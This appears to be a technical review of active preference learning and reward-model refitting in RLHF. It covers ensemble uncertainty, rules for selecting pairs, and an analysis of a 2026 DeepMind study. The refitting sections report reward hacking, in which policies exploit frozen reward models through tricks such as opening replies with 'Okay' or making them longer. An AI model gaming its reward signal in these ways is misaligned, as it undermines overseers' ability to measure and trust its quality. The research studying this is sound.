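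Each head's error has a part shared by all heads and a part of its own, and the spread across heads reflects only the second. If the shared error in a reward gap is 1 and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the heads appear accurate to about 0.3, but averaging them, however many there are, doesn't remove the shared error of 1. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same objection to using disagreement among AI judges to decide what to label.

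It is unclear how much a shared backbone matters in practice. The most recent test, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), concerns a network that predicts a robot's movements. Replacing five heads on a shared backbone with five independently initialised networks improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 2, but the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total. At matched capacity the improvement was a factor of 1.8, too small for that comparison to detect reliably. Sharing a backbone probably makes ensembles overconfident, but this experiment does not show by how much for reward models.

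### Filtering in a small subspace

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, restrict the uncertainty to a few directions in the space of network weights. Their method, PreferenceEKF, writes the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Av,

where v contains only 200 numbers. A short training run on a few initial labels provides θ₀, and the columns of A are the main directions in which the weights moved during that run. Random directions also work if there are enough of them.

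The method keeps a normal distribution over v, with mean m and covariance S, and updates it with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. Let g be the gradient of the reward gap with respect to v, and let s² = gᵀSg. If the filter's noise variance equals the label's variance, w, the update after a label c is

m ← m + Sg · (c − p)/(1 + ws²)

S ← S − w · Sg gᵀS/(1 + ws²).

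The mean moves in proportion to c − p, as in ordinary gradient descent, but it moves further in directions that are still uncertain. The variance of the gap falls to s²/(1 + ws²), as it does for linear rewards. The covariance has 40,000 entries. One can draw any number of reward functions from the distribution without training more networks.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots and mazes, with 60 labels per task from a simulated labeller. It predicted held-out preferences at least as well as four alternatives, and ran about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks because it processes each label only once. However, policies trained on the resulting rewards performed about the same whichever active method had chosen the labels. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach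 will work for reward models the size of a language model. Another limitation is that the method assigns no uncertainty to directions outside the subspace.

### Uncertain rewards and near-even labels

An even chance of either label can mean two very different things. The labels so far may leave the reward gap uncertain, or they may show clearly that the responses are about equally good. Suppose that two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, remain equally plausible for six responses:

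| Response | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| C | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| D | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| E | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| F | −9.0 | −5.0 |

A beats B with probability 0.52 under both r₁ and r₂. D beats E with probability 0.92 under r₁ and 0.05 under r₂, for an average of 0.49. Both pairs have an average probability close to 0.5, but only the label on D and E helps to tell r₁ from r₂.

The expected information gain makes this distinction precise. Let h(p) be the entropy of a label with probability p, and p̄ the average probability over the plausible reward functions. The gain is

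h(p̄) − average of h(p),

which is the total unpredictability of the label minus the part that would remain if the rewards were known. It is zero for A and B, and 0.67 bits for D and E.

The same idea provides a test of an ensemble's uncertainty. Two people who compare A with B agree about half the time, whereas two who compare D with E agree 88% of the time, so the pairs should get different predictions about several labels at once, even when the predictions about single labels are the same. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, the ten heads predicted single labels about as well as one ordinary reward model, but were much better at predicting several labels jointly.

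The selection rules disagree about which pair to label:

| Rule | What it chooses | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Closest call | The smallest average gap | A and B |
| Gap uncertainty (APO) | The largest spread in the gap | D and F |
| Disagreement | The largest variance in the predicted probability | D and E |
| Information gain | The largest h(p̄) − average of h(p) | D and E |
| Double Thompson sampling | The best response under each of two randomly drawn reward functions | A and C |

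Choosing the pair whose predicted outcome is closest to even wastes the label. Gap uncertainty picks D and F because their gap is 10.5 under r₁ and 3.5 under r₂. But D wins at least 97% of the time under both, so the label provides only 0.015 bits of information. D-optimal design avoids this mistake by multiplying by w, and chooses D and E.

Disagreement is the oldest of these rules in deep reinforcement learning. Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 with an ensemble of reward models. Here it selects D and E, an informative pair but the wrong one if the aim is a good policy. The best response is A under r₁ and C under r₂, so choosing a good policy depends on which of those two is better, and the order of D and E is irrelevant. Double Thompson sampling selects A and C, even though their label carries only 0.22 bits. If the two draws give the same response, it draws again.

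### The 2024 experiments with language models

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* compared several of these rules. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses and the rule chose two of them. A simulator built on the much larger Gemini Pro labelled 32 pairs at a time. Gemini Nano never changed. At test time, the reward model picked the best of 100 new responses, and the simulator compared that choice with an ordinary response from Gemini Nano.

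Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels as passive sampling to reach the performance that passive sampling achieved with 30,000. It also did much better than the best rule that used only a single reward estimate. The disagreement rule, which the paper calls infomax, did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. This is what one would expect if it kept refining the rewards of responses like D and E. (The printed algorithm computes the choice probability from raw rewards instead of their exponentials, presumably by mistake.)

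The test suits Thompson sampling particularly well because performance depends on ranking the top few of 100 candidates, and a random pair includes the best candidate only one time in 50.

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes SEA, a system that also trains the policy. SEA draws one reward function from an ensemble and takes the best response under it. If the labellers are users of a live product, it chooses the second response by Thompson sampling again, so that both responses are likely to be good. If they are paid annotators, it chooses the response whose comparison with the first has the most uncertain outcome. In the example, that means pairing A with C if it draws r₁, and C with D if it draws r₂.

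The main experiments used Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model as the labeller. SEA matched passive online training with between a half and a fifth of the labels. Choosing pairs accounts for only part of that saving, because SEA also trains its policy on labels that the ensemble generates, and an ablation showed that these helped. The labeller always preferred the response it scored higher, so the experiments could not show what happens when a rule wastes labels on evenly matched responses.

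Liu, Chen and colleagues also compared three selection rules within SEA. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain gap gave the worst responses during training. But it produced a better final policy than double Thompson sampling, and the mixed rule for paid annotators produced the best. They suggest that double Thompson sampling tends to compare two similarly good responses, which provides little training signal for a DPO-style loss. The success of double Thompson sampling in the Gemini experiments therefore may not carry over to methods that train the policy on the labelled pairs.

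### Redundant questions in a batch

Labellers usually work in parallel, so developers choose a whole batch of pairs before any labels come back. Scoring each pair separately then overestimates the combined value of similar pairs. In the earlier calculation, the first label on a pair reduced the variance by 2, the second by 0.67 and the third by 0.33, but three near-copies scored before labelling would each get a score of 2.

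In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) found this problem in a pool of about 93,000 human-labelled pairs of Reddit summaries. When they selected batches by information gain alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct, and the method did no better than random selection. An earlier study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving also found no benefit from ensemble uncertainty.

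Their remedy, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for unfamiliar prompts:

information gain + η · [log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)/d].

D(x) is large when prompt x lies in a sparse part of the pool, and n(x) counts the prompts already chosen near x. The digamma function ψ behaves much like a logarithm, d is the number of features, and η sets the weight of the bonus. Choosing the first prompt near x raises n(x) from 0 to 1 and lowers the score of x by η/d. BAL-PM updates these counts after every choice, without waiting for labels or retraining. Nearly all of its batches contained only distinct prompts.

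BAL-PM reached the same predictive accuracy as random selection with about 33% fewer labels on Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries, which were outside its training data. The reduction on Reddit was still 31–32% when Melo and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter backbone with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. These results are unusual in relying on human labels.

The saving may be smaller on datasets with less repetition. The Reddit pool has only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so each appears between six and seven times on average, and BAL-PM has many repeats to avoid. Melo and colleagues did not train a policy on the resulting preference model. They also warn that BAL-PM could favour nonsensical prompts if these are scattered across the feature space, since each one would look unfamiliar.

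### Labelling only until the order is clear

The rules so far ignore whether the uncertainty could change the predicted winner. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (February 2026), Zhao and Jun aim to predict the better response correctly in every pair in a pool. A wide confidence interval for the reward gap, such as 2 to 8, can already settle which response is better, while a narrower one that contains zero, such as −0.5 to 0.7, does not.

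Suppose that a share q of the labels goes to each pair, and let H(q) be the average information per label. After n labels, the width of a pair's interval is proportional to √(zᵀH(q)⁻¹z/n), and the order is clear once this falls below the size of the true gap, |θ*ᵀz|. The number of labels needed is therefore proportional to

ρ = min over q of the largest value of zᵀH(q)⁻¹z/(θ*ᵀz)²,

where the largest value is over all pairs in the pool. Classical designs leave out the denominator. Because ρ depends on the actual gaps, the resulting guarantee adapts to the difficulty of the problem.

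The true gaps are unknown in practice, so Zhao and Jun also propose a simple greedy rule, which picks the pair with the largest value of

interval width − |estimated gap|,

where the width is measured from the centre of the interval to one end. The score is negative once the interval excludes zero. They compare this rule with APO's on a problem with d unrelated gaps, all equal to 1 except for one small gap, ε. Apart from constants and logarithms, APO's rule needs d/ε² labels because it keeps labelling every pair about equally often. The greedy rule needs d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200.

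The general guarantee covers a more elaborate algorithm and contains other large terms. The algorithm starts with a warm-up phase that would require more than three million labels in Zhao and Jun's simulation, which had 100 pairs and 15 features, whereas the practical version used 75. The theoretical algorithm also has people label all its main-phase pairs again at the end, because its confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of pairs does not depend on the labels used in the fit.

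In the main experiment, a linear reward head on Gemma 2 was trained on Anthropic's dialogue dataset in batches of 50 labels. Over 50 runs, training on pairs chosen by the greedy rule consistently gave better predictions of held-out preferences than random selection, APO, D-optimal design and two other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then fell behind, while choosing the pairs with the closest predicted rewards started slowly and caught up. When the reward models were used to pick the best of eight responses, the greedy rule was also ahead on average, but some of the confidence intervals for its lead included zero.

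The objective is questionable if the aim is a good policy. It gives the order of two poor responses as much weight as the order of the best two. It also uses many labels on near-ties. Finding the better of two responses takes roughly 10,000 times as many labels when their rewards differ by 0.01 as when they differ by 1, although choosing the wrong one lowers the reward by only 0.01.

### Random selection as a competitor

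Two studies from 2026 found that random selection can match or beat active rules. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer about 60,000 prompts. Each rule chose one pair per prompt, and a large language model judged the responses. The researchers trained a policy with DPO and a separate reward model on each set of labelled pairs, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows the improvement over that model, in percentage points.

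| Rule | Average of four policy benchmarks | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points on the policy benchmarks and 2 points on RewardBench 2 as noise. By that standard, double Thompson sampling was worse than random selection on both measures. Infomax was worse than random selection for training the policy and about equal for training the reward model.

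The two best-performing rules pair responses that are likely to differ in reward. Double reverse Thompson sampling takes the best response under one drawn reward function and the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible reward gap, which would be C and F in the example with six responses. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better policy than 60,000 randomly chosen ones.

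This version of infomax calculates the uncertainty of each reward separately and adds the two, so it does not cleanly test gap uncertainty. In the example, C beats E by 2.0 under r₁ and by 1.9 under r₂, so the gap is almost certain. But both rewards are uncertain, and their standard deviations add up to 2.45. The rule can therefore rate a gap as uncertain when it is well known. The results for double Thompson sampling do not have this problem, and they support the explanation from the SEA experiments that DPO learns little from two similarly good responses.

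Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a different rule in online DPO, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The rule selected the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, and then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. It gave no consistent improvement over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. They argue that responses sampled from the current policy are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to train it well.

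Active selection did make training more stable in one case. When Gemma 2B trained on harmlessness data with a safety model as the judge, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across runs, because some runs collapsed. With the active rule, the average hardly changed. Oh and colleagues found much smaller differences for the stronger models. Their rule does not measure epistemic uncertainty, so the study is weak evidence against methods that use ensembles or information gain.

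## Refitting the reward model as labels arrive

Every rule for choosing pairs uses the current reward model, so developers have to decide how often to refit it, whether to start each fit from scratch, and what to do with pairs from earlier policies. Frequent refits take more computation, but long gaps give the policy time to move towards responses that the reward model gets badly wrong.

### When the policy outruns the reward model

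Policy training raises the probability of responses with high scores, and some of those scores are wrong. Suppose sixteen responses are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the top-scoring response is then overrated by about 0.9, and the lowest is underrated by as much. If the policy keeps training against a frozen reward model, such errors account for more and more of its apparent progress. The reward keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

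Fresh labels correct this because they come from responses the policy now produces. In the example, the model predicts that the top response beats the lowest about 85% of the time, but people prefer it only half the time. The term c − p in the gradient averages −0.35, so new labels shrink the gap on average. Labels on the old policy's responses may not reduce the error at all.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared frozen and updated reward models on mathematics problems. With a frozen model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 at around step 120 and accuracy collapsed. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 55% before training to 29% after. (The paper reports an average of 38.9%, but its five scores average 29.2%.) With a reward model updated at every step, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy rose to 58%.

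Each update in that experiment paired an answer that a rule-based checker had confirmed with a version that a language model had deliberately made wrong, rather than using human labels. Using the checker's verdict directly as the reward gave 57.5%, so the experiment is better evidence against freezing a reward model than for using one in mathematics. It also shows that a fixed benchmark reveals little about whether a policy can exploit a reward model. The reward model scored 89.4% on a test of answer checking before the policy exploited it, and the updated version stayed at about 89.7% throughout.

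Meta had the same problem with human annotators and real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes fifteen versions of a social chat model, built between January 2024 and April 2025 with repeated rounds of data collection and reward modelling. The reward model scored version 12's responses above the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. In a week-long test with users, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now keeps the reward model's win rate for a new version below 65%, and ideally near 60%. That ceiling is based mostly on one failure, and engagement is not the same as quality, but users' behaviour is at least a check that does not depend on the reward model.

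### The limits of correcting known errors

Retraining a reward model once to fix known exploits may not be enough. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling model against a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. They then trained a new reward model on the original 30,000 pairs plus roughly 15,000 aimed at this and other known exploits. A policy trained against the new reward model improved on a counselling benchmark, then declined while its reward kept rising, mostly through different exploits.

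This result does not show that fresh human labels fail, because Baldo and colleagues built the extra pairs automatically. The preferred response in each pair had to score in the old reward model's top quarter, so the pairs could pass that model's other errors on to the new one. They also froze the new model while the policy trained. The result is a reason to keep refitting the reward model during policy training, using labels that do not depend on its own scores.

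Some methods adapt the reward model without any new labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), for example, improves the reward model using groups of responses from the current policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that adaptation may simply lead the policy and its evaluator to converge on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. It also cites evidence that self-generated rewards still need human preference data.

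Refitting matters less when the reward model has few flaws for the policy to exploit. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) learns a reward that separates human demonstrations from a policy's responses. When that reward could not use response length, policies trained with refitting won 84.6% of comparisons, against 83.2% and 83.7% with a frozen reward. The stronger evidence for refitting came from a run in which the reward could use length and the policy exploited it.

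### What to do with old pairs

After several rounds, developers hold pairs from several policies. They can fit to all of them, to the latest round, or to a sample. A small example shows the risk of using only the latest. In the first round, labellers prefer A to B in 8 of 10 comparisons. In the second, they prefer B to C in 6 of 10. Gradient descent, run until it converges, gives these results:

| Second fit | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C |
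|---|---|---|
| From zero, on all 20 labels | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Continued from the first fit, on the new 10 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| From zero, on the new 10 | −0.20 | 0.41 |

In the last row, B overtakes A because the fit no longer uses the evidence about A. Continuing from the first fit keeps A ahead, but the gap still shrinks by 0.55. The second round raised B's reward to put it above C, and it had no labels involving A to preserve A's lead. The same can happen in a network whenever new pairs change parameters that the fit to older comparisons depends on.

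Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared ways of combining preference data over four rounds. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of the labellers. After one round, optimising the policy too far, to a KL divergence above about 200, drove its true reward below zero. After four rounds, the true reward stayed positive with every way of combining the data. Fitting to all the pairs worked best. Fitting to a sample from all rounds, no larger than the latest round's data, did only slightly better than fitting to the latest round alone.

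That last comparison suggests that keeping everything helps mainly because it provides more labels. It doesn't show that an old pair is worth as much as a new one. A misspecified reward model may also be a reason to favour recent pairs, since its best fit depends on which responses people compared. But old labels are already paid for, and discarding them saves only computation. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation.

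### Restarting or continuing

Wolf and colleagues start every reward model from the same base. One reason to do so is to avoid memorisation. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes a catastrophic collapse in reward-model performance on a second pass over the same data. If developers continue from the last model and train on all the pairs at every refit, the model trains on the older pairs again each time. Restarting from the base allows developers to train each model on every pair only once.

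Restarting the reward model takes more computation than continuing to train it. With 200,000 labels in batches of 64, one pass takes 3,125 updates. Restarting after every 400 batches, and once more at the end, takes about 14,300 updates, and restarting after every batch would take 4.9 million. Ackermann and colleagues also call retraining after every policy update infeasible. A model that continues from its last state, with one update per new batch, needs only 3,125 updates and uses each label once, but it risks the kind of forgetting shown in the table.

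The same choice arises for the policy. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, restarting it from the initial model each round was the most reliable option. A policy carried over from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward models had improved. Any procedure that continually updates one policy needs some way to avoid this.

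### How many labels between fits

In theory, batch size matters fairly little. Many algorithms with regret guarantees refit on all the data after every comparison. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) bounds the regret over T rounds by a multiple of √T, ignoring logarithms, and finds that collecting k pairs per round divides the bound by √k. The bound on average regret per round is then proportional to 1/√(kT), which depends only on the total number of labels. This can't hold for very few rounds, because the first policy is chosen before any labels arrive.

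For bandits that observe ordinary payoffs instead of comparisons, *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) proves that about log log T batches are enough to keep the usual rate, up to logarithmic factors. With T = 200,000, log log T is 2.5, so a handful of updates might be enough, depending on the constants. But these algorithms choose among options using estimates designed for that purpose. They don't train a neural policy for thousands of steps against a frozen network, which causes overoptimisation, so experiments are a better guide to when to refit.

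### The setup of *Efficient Exploration at Scale*

The largest reported gain from frequent updates comes from a March 2026 study by Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who also used uncertainty-based selection. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on demonstrations but not on preferences. They used 200,000 prompts for training, each for one comparison, plus 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for evaluation. The prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics, summarising and other common tasks.

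The preference labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human choices. It scored both responses, converted the difference in scores into a Bradley–Terry probability, and drew the label at random with that probability. The same simulator measured performance as the average probability that the trained policy's response would be preferred to the initial model's.

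Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures:

| Procedure | Responses come from | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The initial model | One pass over all pairs | Trained afterwards |
| Periodic | The policy from the last refit | Restarted every 400 batches, on all pairs so far | Restarted at each refit |
| Online | The current policy, two of sixteen at random | One step per batch of 64 labels | Updated after each step |
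| Information-directed | The current policy, the most uncertain pair of sixteen | As online, plus an ensemble | As online |

The periodic procedure refits after every 25,600 labels. Until then it is identical to offline training.

### The two updates and the affirmative nudge

The reward update is one gradient step on the preference loss for the newest 64 labels. AdamW applies the step after clipping, which limits the gradient's size. The policy update then uses the reward model's prediction instead of the label itself. For an ordered pair of responses, y and y′, let p be the predicted probability that y wins. The update is

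(p − ½ + ε) · ∇log π(y|x) − β · Σ ∇KL(π_anchor ‖ π),

where the sum runs over the tokens of y. The anchor is a moving average of the policy's own past parameters. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy changes, not how far it ends up from the initial model.

Asghari and colleagues call the small positive constant ε an affirmative nudge. Without it, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results than the nudge.

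Writing out the update for both orders of a pair shows what ε does. Leaving out the penalty, the two add up to

(p − ½) · [∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y′|x)] + ε · [∇log π(y|x) + ∇log π(y′|x)].

The first part only widens the difference between the two log-probabilities, which it can do while both fall. The second part pushes both up. If p is 0.7 and ε is 0.02, the weights on the two responses are 0.22 and −0.18 instead of 0.2 and −0.2. Over many responses drawn from the full policy, this push would average to zero. But these responses are sampled from only the five most likely tokens at each step, so the push moves probability towards those tokens and away from the rest. It plausibly works because it stops probability from shifting to tokens that the sampler never draws, where no comparison can correct it. Asghari and colleagues present it only as a fix that worked.

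Each online step also gets a lot of policy training out of 64 labels. The policy first trains on the labelled pairs and on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to the same prompts. It then trains on 64 more prompts without labels, using the top two and bottom two of sixteen responses to each. In all, it generates 2,048 responses per step. Versions without a reward model may have done worse because they had no separate model to score the responses that the labeller never saw.

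### The ensemble and its queries

Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small heads to the reward model's backbone for the information-directed procedure. Each head has its own prior function (a fixed random network) and adds its output to the main reward estimate. Together, the heads increase the parameter count by less than 5%. The researchers trained the backbone through the main estimate exactly as in the online procedure, then updated the heads with the backbone frozen.

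Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and the disagreement rule sends the labeller the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across the ensemble. One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The most uncertain pair was "positive" and "Neutral". The least uncertain was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and a choice between those two would reveal almost nothing about the right answer.

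### Ten times measured, a thousand times projected

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed procedure matched offline training on 200,000. This is a measured gain of more than ten times.

The 1,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each procedure's win rate after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants for that procedure. According to the fitted curves, the information-directed procedure with a million labels would match offline training with a billion. That takes the offline curve 5,000 times beyond the largest dataset they used.

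The projection is very sensitive to b. The number of offline labels needed for equal win rates grows as n raised to the ratio of the two values of b. A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies a ratio of about 2.2. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230. The formula also assumes that both procedures approach a win rate of 100%. If offline training levelled off below that, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the gain would have no finite value. A larger experiment is worth running to test the projection.

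### Online updating or better pairs?

Asghari and colleagues plot all four procedures but report a gain in label efficiency only for the full one over offline training. Comparing the online and information-directed procedures isolates the effect of pair selection fairly well, since the other main change is a multilayer head, which did not help the other procedures. Many more things change between the offline and online procedures. Besides using fresher responses and incremental updates, the online procedure adds the nudge, learns from the best and worst of sixteen responses instead of random pairs, and trains on extra prompts.

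The comparison with the periodic procedure also doesn't show how much the refitting schedule matters, because that procedure has not yet made its first refit at 20,000 labels, where the tenfold gain appears. A fairer comparison would use a version that refits every 2,000 labels, with the nudge and the same policy pairs.

In theory, online updating alone can work well. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that greedy refitting, with no deliberate exploration, can keep total regret bounded however long it runs. The proof assumes bounded rewards and, like the earlier proof for greedy sampling, involves a factor that can be exponentially large.

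The two studies in which random pairs matched or beat some active rules cast doubt on the value of selection. Oh and colleagues found this even when GPT-5 models supplied the labels. But their results and those of Melikidze and colleagues may not conflict with DeepMind's, because in both studies the policy learned only from the selected pairs. In DeepMind's procedure, the policy also learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, so a pair can help train the reward model even if it would be a poor training example for the policy. On this evidence, most of the tenfold gain could come from the online procedure, but nobody has published the ablation that would test this.

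### How far the result carries over to people

The simulated labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with one reward function for everyone. Real labellers disagree with one another, get tired and sometimes have preferences that no reward function can represent. Asghari and colleagues argue that because the simulator is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models, its choices are complex enough for the results to carry over. This answers the concern that the labels were too easy to learn, but it doesn't account for disagreement among labellers.

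Using the same simulator for labels and evaluation is a more serious problem. If the simulator has a bias that people do not share, a procedure that learns the bias faster gets a higher win rate. Oh and colleagues saw an extreme case of this when a small, weak reward model both labelled the pairs and judged the results. Some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten points. A Gemini-based simulator should be much harder to exploit, but a separate judge or a modest sample of human comparisons would have tested this directly.

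The simulator also returns labels instantly. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and each must finish before the next begins. At one round an hour, that takes 13 days of continuous labelling, and at one a day it takes more than ten months. Meta's fifteen versions took sixteen months. Larger batches would mean fewer rounds, but Asghari and colleagues do not report how much of the gain would remain.

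Other groups can't easily check the results, because the prompts are internal to Google and the paper leaves out some settings, including the values of ε and β. Asghari and colleagues say they do not intend to give enough detail to reproduce the results. No independent replication appears to have been published as of early December 2026.
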